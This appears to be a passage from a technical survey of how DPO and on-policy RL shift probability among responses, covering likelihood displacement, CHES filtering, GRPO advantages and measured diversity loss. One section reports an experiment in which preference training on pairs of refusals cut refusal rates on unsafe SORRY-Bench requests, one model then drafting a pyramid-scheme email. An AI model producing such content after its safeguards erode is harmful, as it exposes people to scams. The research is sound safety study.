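| DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

"No" goes from 7 times as likely as "Never" to 55 times as likely, so the loss falls. But "Never" is a stronger form of "No" here, so moving the model away from "Never" and towards "No" also moves it towards "Yes". "Nope", an acceptable answer that appears in no pair, also loses most of its probability.

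In real models, much of the difference between the unembeddings of two similar tokens is unrelated to the chosen token. Razin and colleagues split $W_c - W_r$ into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer in all six cases they measured. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, it had length 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the other part. So it is unsurprising that probability goes to tokens unrelated to "No", although the lengths alone don't predict that it goes to "Yes".

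The theory simplifies by treating $h$ as something training can adjust directly, whereas in a real network many layers of shared parameters produce it. It also describes the change at only one instant, but the unembeddings, $h$ and the probabilities all change as training continues.

### Training on one prompt

Razin and colleagues tested the single-token case on three open models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After one round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt with $\beta = 0.1$, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step. The table gives the average of the largest fall in the chosen token's probability:

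| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
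| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest drop in Llama-3-8B was harmless because "Yes" lost nearly all its probability to versions in lower case or with a leading space, which a reader would take as the same answer. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the two compared tokens were similar, as with "No" and "Never".

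How seriously to take these reversals depends on their timing, because the table shows the largest fall between any two steps, not the fall from start to end. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. After 25 steps, a version of "no" with a space in front had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the biggest gainers.

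In four of the six cases, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than before training. Only the other two cases, OLMo-1B with "No" over "Never" and Llama-3-8B with "Yes" over "No", could therefore count as displacement under the formal definition. In both, the probability ended up on other spellings of the chosen word. The early reversals still matter in practice, because a normal training run uses each prompt only once or a few times and may stop before the probability recovers.

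The experiment also weakens some earlier explanations, which blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. None of these is necessary for displacement, since it occurred in a model with eight billion parameters trained on one prompt, and also in models without supervised fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, however, tokens with a different meaning gained notable probability only in Gemma-2B. Replacing DPO with IPO did not reliably help. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

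### Adding more pairs

A chosen response can also lose probability because of how it compares with the responses in its other pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare two win rates for each response. The true win rate is how often judges prefer it to the responses it is paired with in training. The model-implied win rate is the same rate computed from the policy's implicit rewards. They show that a gradient step raises the response's probability if the true rate is higher than the implied one, and lowers it if the true rate is lower.

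Whether training raises or lowers a response's probability depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose judges prefer the answer "salt water" to "sunlight" 90% of the time and to "lemon juice" 40% of the time. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero, so every implied win rate is 50%. If "salt water" is compared with the other two answers equally often, its true win rate is 65% and its probability rises. If nine in ten of its comparisons are with "lemon juice", its true win rate is 45% and its probability falls, even though it is the chosen response in some pairs.

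This cannot explain displacement in datasets with one label per pair. A response that appears once, as the chosen one, has a recorded win rate of 100%, which is higher than any finite implicit reward can imply, so the theorem predicts that the response always gains probability. The theorem also predicts that responses outside the data keep their probability, which can't be exactly right because probabilities must sum to one. It leaves out how an update on one response affects the others.

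Kim and colleagues compared one training step on a single pair with one step on a whole batch of pairs. After the single-pair step, the chosen response and a response similar in meaning gained probability, the rejected response lost probability, and unrelated responses barely changed. After the batch step, many of the chosen responses lost probability. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts.

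Razin and colleagues derive how one preference pair interferes with another when responses are single tokens. For two prompts A and B, training on B's pair makes A's chosen token less likely if that token is B's rejected one. It can also do so when the pairs have no token in common, if the model, given A, already finds B's chosen token more likely than B's rejected one. The interference requires the hidden embeddings of the two prompts to have a positive inner product, as all those they checked in their single-token dataset did.

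### A similarity score for whole responses

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues add up the embeddings along the chosen response to get $H_c$ and along the rejected response to get $H_r$. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

The first term estimates how much the update against the rejected response also lowers the chosen response's probability. It is large when the network represents the two responses similarly. The second term estimates how much the update toward the chosen response raises that response's probability. The higher the score, the more likely the chosen response is to lose probability rather than gain it.

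The score simplifies an exact formula in which each pair of positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that, on average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive across the models and datasets they checked, so the score uses 1 for all of them. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

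To test it, they ranked the pairs in two public datasets by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted these changes.

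The score depends partly on response length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected response would score $100 \times 150 - 100^2 = 5{,}000$. With a 50-token rejected response, the pair would score −5,000. Real embeddings are similar enough to one another for length to matter, since over 99% of the relevant inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

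One of the lowest-scoring pairs for that model consists of a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token reply with no recipe. A high-scoring pair for Gemma-2B consists of two tutorials on braiding hair, where the chosen one has 268 tokens and the rejected one has 564. Razin and colleagues did not test how well length alone predicts displacement. For filtering, they use a version of the score that divides by response length, which would give zero in both artificial cases above.

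### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The clearest harm from displacement occurred when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They trained on 85% of about 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to each request. Another model classified each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one.

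The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and dispreferred responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses declined and offered, in the same words, to help with something else. After DPO on the whole dataset, the model wrote the email when given the same prompt.

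| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The data did not reward helpfulness, so the models did not trade safety for it, and no pair had a compliant response marked as preferred over a refusal. Training only on the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate as much as training on all the pairs, and so did training only on the pairs with two non-refusals.

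Each pair of refusals is like "No" and "Never" in that both responses are acceptable and the label reflects a small difference in quality or wording. DPO still widens the probability gap between them. Because the two responses share most of what makes them refusals, lowering the probability of the dispreferred one also lowers the probability of the preferred one.

### What the fixes changed

Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent this: keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and training on different pairs. The different pairs came from SORRY-Bench itself, which has responses written by various other models and labelled by people.

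| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same, with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

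Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, although the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. In Gemma-2B-IT, their log-probability fell by 46 with filtering, and refusals became more common. Without filtering it fell by 59, and refusals became much rarer. A falling log-probability for the chosen responses is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, because the lost probability may go to other refusals or to harmful answers. Finding out which requires sampling from the model or scoring those answers.

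The filter mostly kept pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, and removed pairs in which both responses were of the same type. A developer who already has a judge for refusals could select such mixed pairs directly. The score is more useful where no simple category separates good responses from bad ones, but Razin and colleagues leave to later work the question of how useful it is for general instruction following.

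It also discards most of the data. Keeping 5% of the pairs left only about 18. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information about which of two similar responses is better.

### When a model's own responses are too similar

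Only the pairs generated by the models being trained caused this harm, so on-policy data is not sufficient to prevent displacement. But the experiment doesn't show that off-policy data is safer, because the two sets of pairs also differed in other ways. Every human-labelled pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, and Razin and colleagues trained on those pairs at one-fifth of the learning rate.

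The training was also on-policy only at the start, because each model wrote all its responses before DPO began. If a model had written new responses after it started complying with unsafe requests, the judge would have marked the compliant ones as worse, and some pairs would have trained the model against them. A fixed set of refusals has no such pairs.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, found better results with a model's own responses, and the way they built their pairs helps explain the difference. Their models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem. GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, and problems whose solutions were uniformly good or bad were left out. For off-policy data, they used the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and the output of a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as rejected ones. The table gives the share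 of test answers that received full marks from GPT-4:

| Training | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both responses on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected response on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the chosen response on-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both responses off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs did best in both models, though the fully off-policy pairs came within a percentage point in the larger one. The on-policy solutions differed clearly in quality, unlike most of the refusals.

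Squeezing is weaker if the model already gives the rejected response a fairly high probability, which is a reason to use the model's own samples. But displacement through similarity is weaker if the two responses differ clearly, and two samples from one model often don't. Taking the best and worst of several samples can meet both conditions, unless all of the samples are nearly alike.

### Where the lost probability goes

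*3D-Properties* is named for three patterns that Yan and colleagues describe in DPO. The probability of the rejected response drops drastically. Training then degrades into suppressing rejected responses and can no longer raise the probability of chosen ones. The lost probability disperses to responses that appear in none of the training pairs.

They derive the first two patterns by differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. With $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ as the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response,

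$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_r} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the derivative for the rejected response is 20 times as large as the derivative for the chosen one. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit when $\beta$ is below one, while the derivative for the chosen response shrinks to zero.

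This imbalance arises largely because the changes are measured in probability rather than log-probability. A change of 0.001 is a tenth of the rejected response's probability but only a two-hundredth of the chosen one's. In log-probability, the two pushes are equal, as the DPO gradient shows, so the formula alone can't explain why the chosen response's probability falls. To explain that, Yan and colleagues point out that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, which is close to Razin and colleagues' explanation.

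They show the third pattern in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which appear in no preference pair. They started the compared responses at a probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data and 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. With the on-policy start, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and the two unseen responses gained little probability. All three patterns were also relatively mild, which they attribute to the rejected responses taking longer to become very unlikely.

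That lost probability goes to unseen responses is partly just arithmetic. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, if the chosen and rejected responses together lose probability, other responses must gain it. With long texts, almost every possible response is unseen, including most good ones. The other two accounts say more about which of them gain:

| Account | What gains | What happens to a rare acceptable response |
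|---|---|---|
| Squeezing effect | The likeliest response | It usually loses, and more so the rarer it is |
| Dispersion (*3D-Properties*) | Responses in no pair, in no particular order | It tends to gain if it is in no pair |
| Difference between the compared responses | Responses that differ from the rejected one in the way the chosen one does | It may gain or lose, depending on what it resembles |

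The single-token experiments favour the last explanation. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" reached 0.99, and then nearly all of it moved to other spellings of the word. Squeezing alone would have moved probability towards "Yes", and random dispersion would not have moved it specifically to those other spellings.

For whole responses, the evidence is more mixed. Razin and colleagues give a formula for the change in any response's probability, but the signs of some coefficients are hard to predict, so they can't say in general which kinds of response gain. The changes that Ren and Sutherland tracked during DPO are explained partly by squeezing and partly by how closely responses resemble the pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* lists another pattern, "valley collapse", in which regions that are already unlikely lose a disproportionate amount of probability.

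It matters less which account applies when only a few answers are right. Razin and colleagues note that in mathematics almost any displacement is catastrophic, because nearly every response that could gain probability is wrong. In open-ended tasks, where many answers are acceptable, they think displacement may often be benign, since DPO has improved general instruction following in many models. But average quality can improve while rare good answers disappear, so these improvements don't show that training has preserved those answers.

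## How on-policy training treats unlikely responses

The squeezing effect is strongest when training pushes down a response that the model would rarely have written. On-policy training uses only responses that the model has just written, so one might expect it to spare unlikely acceptable responses. The argument has four steps:

1. Training pushes a response up or down only when the policy samples it.
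2. The policy seldom samples an unlikely response.
3. Most downward pushes therefore land on likely responses.
4. Pushing down a likely response frees probability for the others.

Each step is partly true, but together they don't show that on-policy training protects unlikely good responses. Updates on other samples can lower a good response's probability, and the policy is never rewarded for a response it never samples.

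### The expected update

A policy-gradient step raises the average reward of the policy's responses, $\sum_y p_y r_y$. Suppose each response has its own logit. The softmax derivatives from the squeezing calculation then give the expected push on each logit:

$$\Delta z_y = \eta\, p_y\,(r_y - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

The factor $p_y$ reflects how often the policy samples the response, and the bracket compares its reward with the average. Take the four answers about apples from earlier, with a reward of 1 for lemon juice, 0.8 for salt water and honey, and 0 for sunlight. The average reward is 0.908, and one step with $\eta = 1$ gives:

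| Answer | Reward | Start | Change in logit | After the step | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon juice | 1 | 0.70 | +0.064 | 0.718 | +2.5% |
| Salt water | 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.022 | 0.188 | −5.9% |
| Honey | 0.8 | 0.06 | −0.006 | 0.057 | −4.5% |
| Sunlight | 0 | 0.04 | −0.036 | 0.037 | −7.3% |

Honey is a good answer, but its reward is below the average, which lemon juice mostly determines. Training therefore lowers honey's logit, but this causes only about a seventh of honey's drop in probability. The rest comes from the rise in lemon juice's logit, which gives lemon juice a larger share of the total probability.

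Honey's lower reward might justify some of this loss. We can rule this out by giving all three working answers a reward of 1 and sunlight 0. One step then raises the probability of lemon juice by 0.8% and lowers that of salt water by 1.2% and honey by 1.7%. If small steps continue until sunlight has fallen from 4% to 0.4%, lemon juice reaches 87%, salt water 10% and honey 2.6%. If sunlight had fallen by the same amount but the ratios between the other answers had stayed the same, honey would have ended at 6.2%. Honey loses more than half of its probability even though it has the same reward as lemon juice, so the updates suppress it as a side effect.

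A KL penalty would oppose this drift, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps the reference model's probability ratio between equally good answers. But the penalty's expected gradient on a response's logit also contains the factor $p_y$, so the penalty is weak for rare responses.

In the earlier calculation, a single step that pushed down sunlight cut honey by 39%. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.7% or 4.5% here, because the earlier step didn't scale with sunlight's probability, while the expected on-policy update weights sunlight by its probability of 0.04. When the three working answers have equal rewards, the on-policy update is exactly the earlier push-down multiplied by 0.04, so a step 25 times as large would reproduce it. In this case, on-policy sampling slows the squeezing but doesn't change its direction.

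### Where the pushes land

On-policy training directly pushes only the responses it samples, but the honey example shows that a response's probability can also change because those of other responses do. In a real network, shared parameters extend this effect to other prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes fully on-policy training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics questions. Even on questions they had not yet solved, the models gave fewer different answers than before training. Concentrating on the rewarded answers to solved questions apparently made the models less varied on unsolved ones too. Many of the missing answers were presumably wrong, but a model that tries fewer different answers is also less likely to find the right one.

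The policy seldom samples any particular unlikely response, but unlikely responses as a group can still be common. For example, a thousand responses with a probability of one in ten thousand each make up a tenth of all samples. Likewise, if tokens with a probability below 1% together account for 2% of the choices at each position, a 200-token response contains about four of them. On-policy training can therefore push down unlikely tokens, although it probably does so less often than training on another model's text.

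Whether most downward pushes land on likely responses depends on which responses are bad. If lemon juice were the wrong answer, nearly all the downward pushes would land on likely responses. But in the table above, sunlight makes up only 4% of the samples and receives 56% of the total downward push. Once a policy no longer makes common mistakes, the only mistakes left to push down are rare ones.

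Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adds to this imbalance, because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, work out the resulting weights when each response is simply right or wrong. If a fraction $p$ of the group is right, the advantages are

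$$A^+ = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad A^- = -\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

When seven out of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so the update pushes the wrong answer down seven times as hard as it pushes each right answer up.

Lowering the probability of a likely response frees probability for the others, but the most likely of them gain the most. Some evidence suggests that this still helps rare answers. *CoRPO* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Training that only penalised wrong answers improved pass@k at every $k$, while training that only rewarded right answers reduced variety.

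This is surprising because raising the total probability of right answers is the same as lowering that of wrong ones, so for a plain policy gradient the two kinds of training have the same expected update. The difference probably arises because real updates use small batches. If all eight samples are right, training that only penalises errors does not change the model, while training that only rewards successes still makes the sampled answers more likely and the rest less likely. A rare right answer is missing from most batches, so this random drift can easily eliminate it.

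### Good answers that the policy rarely finds

An excellent answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight samples, and in 3% of groups of 32. In the other groups, training cannot reward it directly.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse what follows when several answers are correct. For two correct answers with probabilities $p_1 > p_2$, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio is proportional to

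$$A^+ K\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

where $K$ is the number of samples per prompt. The likelier answer pulls ahead, which widens the gap and makes the next change larger. Once an answer's probability is far below $1/K$, it usually receives no direct push and loses probability as the others grow.

They confirmed each part of this cycle in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability exactly. Even when all outputs started out equally likely, GRPO collapsed onto one of the correct ones, depending on which happened to come up more often in the early samples. Their runs had no KL penalty to pull the policy back towards its starting point.

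Whether an answer below the threshold can recover depends on the other answers in its group, although Lochab and colleagues say that it cannot. A rare answer that is the only correct one in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, which pushes its probability up strongly, but its advantage is zero if the other seven are also correct. Rare answers are therefore most at risk when the model already has a common answer that works, as with honey and lemon juice.

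Off-policy data has an advantage here because a person can write an answer that the model would produce once in a million attempts, and training can raise that answer's probability immediately. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues similarly say that off-policy learning can expose a model to behaviour it wouldn't yet produce reliably, while on-policy learning improves behaviour in the situations the model reaches.

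### Mode-seeking and mode-covering training

Tajwar and colleagues place these effects in a wider framework that distinguishes mode-seeking from mode-covering training. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, such as one good answer among several. Mode-seeking training quickly moves probability onto some of the good answers, while mode-covering training raises the probability of all of them.

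The difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Optimising the KL-regularised objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the policy's own responses. Supervised training on responses from the target policy $\pi^*$ minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the target's responses.

Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of 50% each. If the policy gives the second one only 1%, the reverse divergence is 0.64 and the forward divergence is 1.61. If the policy gives it one in a million, the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69, while the forward divergence reaches 6.2. Dropping a good answer that is already unlikely adds little to the reverse divergence, because the policy almost never samples it.

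With unlimited training, the two methods would agree. Tajwar and colleagues show that they differ on the way there, which matters because developers usually stop training early. When each response has its own logit, one step changes the logits as follows, with $p$ as the current probability and $q$ as the target:

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q - p) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p\left(\log\frac{q}{p} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right)$$

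The reverse update contains the same factor $p$ as the policy gradient. Take a weaker model that usually recommends sunlight, and a target that favours lemon juice and salt water equally. With $\eta = 1$, the changes are:

| Answer | Current | Target | Forward change | Reverse change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon juice | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.47 |
| Salt water | 0.01 | 0.45 | +0.44 | +0.05 |
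| Sunlight | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 | −0.52 |

Both updates lower the probability of "sunlight" about equally. The forward update raises "salt water" the most, because it is furthest below its target. The reverse update mostly raises "lemon juice" at first and raises "salt water" later.

Tajwar and colleagues argue that offline methods with a negative gradient, such as DPO, are mode-seeking like on-policy training, because the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the responses that are already most likely. Supervised training on good responses is not mode-seeking in this way. They regard mode-seeking as a strength, because concentrating probability on some of the good responses improves the policy faster.

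They also found that on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. This is compatible with the idea that on-policy training neglects rare answers, because their tasks let the policy reach unlikely responses gradually. In one task, the reward favoured short responses. A policy that usually writes long responses will sometimes write a slightly shorter one and get a higher reward, and repeating this leads it to lengths that it almost never produced at first. The policy can't reach a rare answer this way if no similar responses earn partial reward.

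### Measured losses of variety

Experiments on complete models confirm that on-policy training can reduce variety. In an early measurement of this effect, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023) trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, using supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

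After PPO, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording (measured by distinct word sequences) and in meaning (measured by the similarity of sentence embeddings). A third measure, how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Raising the KL penalty made summaries of the same post even less varied, although it should have kept the policy closer to the fine-tuned model.

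The objective itself may cause part of this loss. Slocum and colleagues calculated that, at usual values of $\beta$, it turns mild preferences into near certainties. Kirk and colleagues compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning, not with DPO, so their results don't show whether off-policy preference training would have caused a smaller loss.

Later studies of the OLMo models help with that comparison because the developer releases a copy of each model after every training stage. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that DPO reduced variety much more than supervised fine-tuning did in two OLMo models with seven billion parameters. In the newer model, a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, had little further effect.

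Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, extended this to 13 versions of Olmo 3 and 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The Think models reason in writing before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models skip fine-tuning and DPO and go straight from pre-training to on-policy reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in semantic variety at each stage, in percentage points of the pre-trained model's variety:

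| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

On-policy reinforcement learning has the smallest effect in this table, but it was the last training stage for the Think and Instruct models, when little variety remained. Karouzos and colleagues point out that little variety remained before DPO in the Think models, too. They attribute much of the difference between the Think and Instruct models to training data, since the fine-tuning data for Think came from only two other models.

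RL-Zero avoids the problem of order, but it may have kept its variety partly because training changed the model little. In story writing, it had about as much variety as the pre-trained model and won only about half of its comparisons with that model. Training can reduce variety more where the reward applies directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed 37% of the pre-trained model's variety.

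Variety also falls when wrong answers disappear. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct outputs only, on tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the drop there came from losing wrong answers.

### Correct answers that gain little or lose

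When answers can be checked, researchers can also track acceptable responses individually. Deng, Ren and colleagues had small models answer each mathematics question in a set eight times, and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the same model, applied a single GRPO update, and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed.

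Deng and colleagues found that on-policy training made many right answers only slightly more likely and some less likely, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement. In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, it occurred on a significant share of the questions. The model had just written every response itself, so on-policy sampling doesn't prevent the displacement found in DPO.

Removing the downward pushes on wrong answers made right answers gain several times as much probability on many questions. On the questions with the smallest gains, the wrong answers were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. Pushing these answers down also pushed down the reasoning they shared with the right answers, the mechanism Razin and colleagues described for DPO.

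Further tests support this explanation. Deng and colleagues again used similarity between hidden embeddings to score each token in the wrong answers by how much penalising it was expected to harm the right answers. Sparing the highest-scoring tokens raised the gains on every question, while sparing the same number of random tokens helped only a little.

Downward pushes are still useful overall. After full training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% without the downward pushes. On some questions, the right answers even gained less when the pushes were removed.

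The problem can be more severe in longer tasks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions using a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, the reward kept rising while correct responses became steadily less likely. After step 120, their probability fell sharply, and training eventually collapsed. In single-update tests during this last phase, correct responses lost probability on more than half the questions.

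The explanation there is that wrong responses resembled correct ones and were also unlikely. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a good search query, so penalising them also penalised a correct first step. Unlikely responses produce larger gradients, which strengthens this harm, and text returned by the search engine lowers the probability of the words the model generates next. On-policy samples can therefore be unlikely enough to cause the problem. The failure was not squeezing, because the model's predictions became less peaked. PPO was comparatively stable on such tasks in earlier work, which suggests that the failure is due more to GRPO than to on-policy sampling in general.

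### Rare proofs that training neglects

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied rare correct responses in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They used about 9,600 theorems for training, with 32 attempts at each, and tested the trained model on 200 others.

GRPO clearly raised the chance of finding a proof within 1 to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts, the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original. Success over many attempts depends mostly on theorems that the model rarely proves. If training raised the probability of every correct proof by 20%, the chance of at least one proof in 512 attempts would rise from 63% to 70% for a theorem that the model had proved once in 512 attempts on average. For a theorem it had proved once in eight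 attempts, the chance would stay at practically 100%.

He and colleagues ranked the attempts at each of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the original model, then checked how often the correct ones had become more likely by the end of training. Correct proofs that were more likely at the start gained probability more often, and the least likely ones almost never did. He and colleagues call this rank bias.

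Sampling frequency alone doesn't explain this result, because the policy had sampled all of these proofs and the rare ones received the same advantage as other correct proofs in their group. He and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimiser. Another possible explanation is that updates to shared parameters affect similar proofs together. A typical proof resembles many other rewarded proofs, so it becomes more likely when training raises their probability, while an unusual proof gains mostly from its own update. Lochab and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this explanation, since they count all solutions that use the same strategy as one answer.

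Two changes to the updates reduced the bias. The original model proved 7,707 of the training theorems within 32 attempts, and a model undergoing ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. Adding a reward that favours rarer correct proofs raised the number to 8,023. Making two passes over each batch instead of one raised it to 8,008, probably because the likely proofs soon reach PPO's clipping limit and the second pass then acts mainly on the others. Both variants also used a stronger KL penalty. Used alone in a separate run, that penalty stopped the decline in performance over many attempts but barely improved on the original model.

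The decline is not inevitable. DeepSeek's own version of this model, also trained with GRPO, proved 87.5% of the 200 test theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original. But DeepSeek has not released its training problems, so they may include some of the test theorems.

### Losses that hide gains

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute some researchers' view that a falling pass@k at large $k$ is evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing new. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs with eight attempts per problem. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

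They argue that most updates cannot improve pass@256. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts almost certainly include a success. Further training on the problem would then only concentrate probability on the solutions that the model already prefers. But the estimate is rough. A problem that the model solves 0.3% of the time has a pass@256 of only 54%, yet about 2% of groups of eight attempts at it will include a success.

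Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model solved a non-trivial share of these, but it failed on a larger number that the original model had solved. Chance could explain some of these changes. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training.

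Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. When all eight attempts failed, there was no correct answer to reward, so training could only make wrong answers less likely. Some of the probability taken from them must have shifted to correct answers that the model had rarely found.

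## Experiments comparing on-policy and off-policy training

In most direct comparisons, on-policy training produces the better model. But most of these experiments measured only win rates, rewards or test scores, which can rise while rare good answers disappear. The main exception is the 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues, which also tracked the probability of the chosen responses.

### One loss, two sources of responses

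Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss throughout and changed only where the responses came from. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on a public dataset and used it instead of human judges to relabel every pair. The offline policy and the preference model used to judge the online policy's responses were both trained on the relabelled pairs, and each had 770 million parameters.

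The golden model scored each policy by comparing the policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy. The experiments used this procedure on four datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

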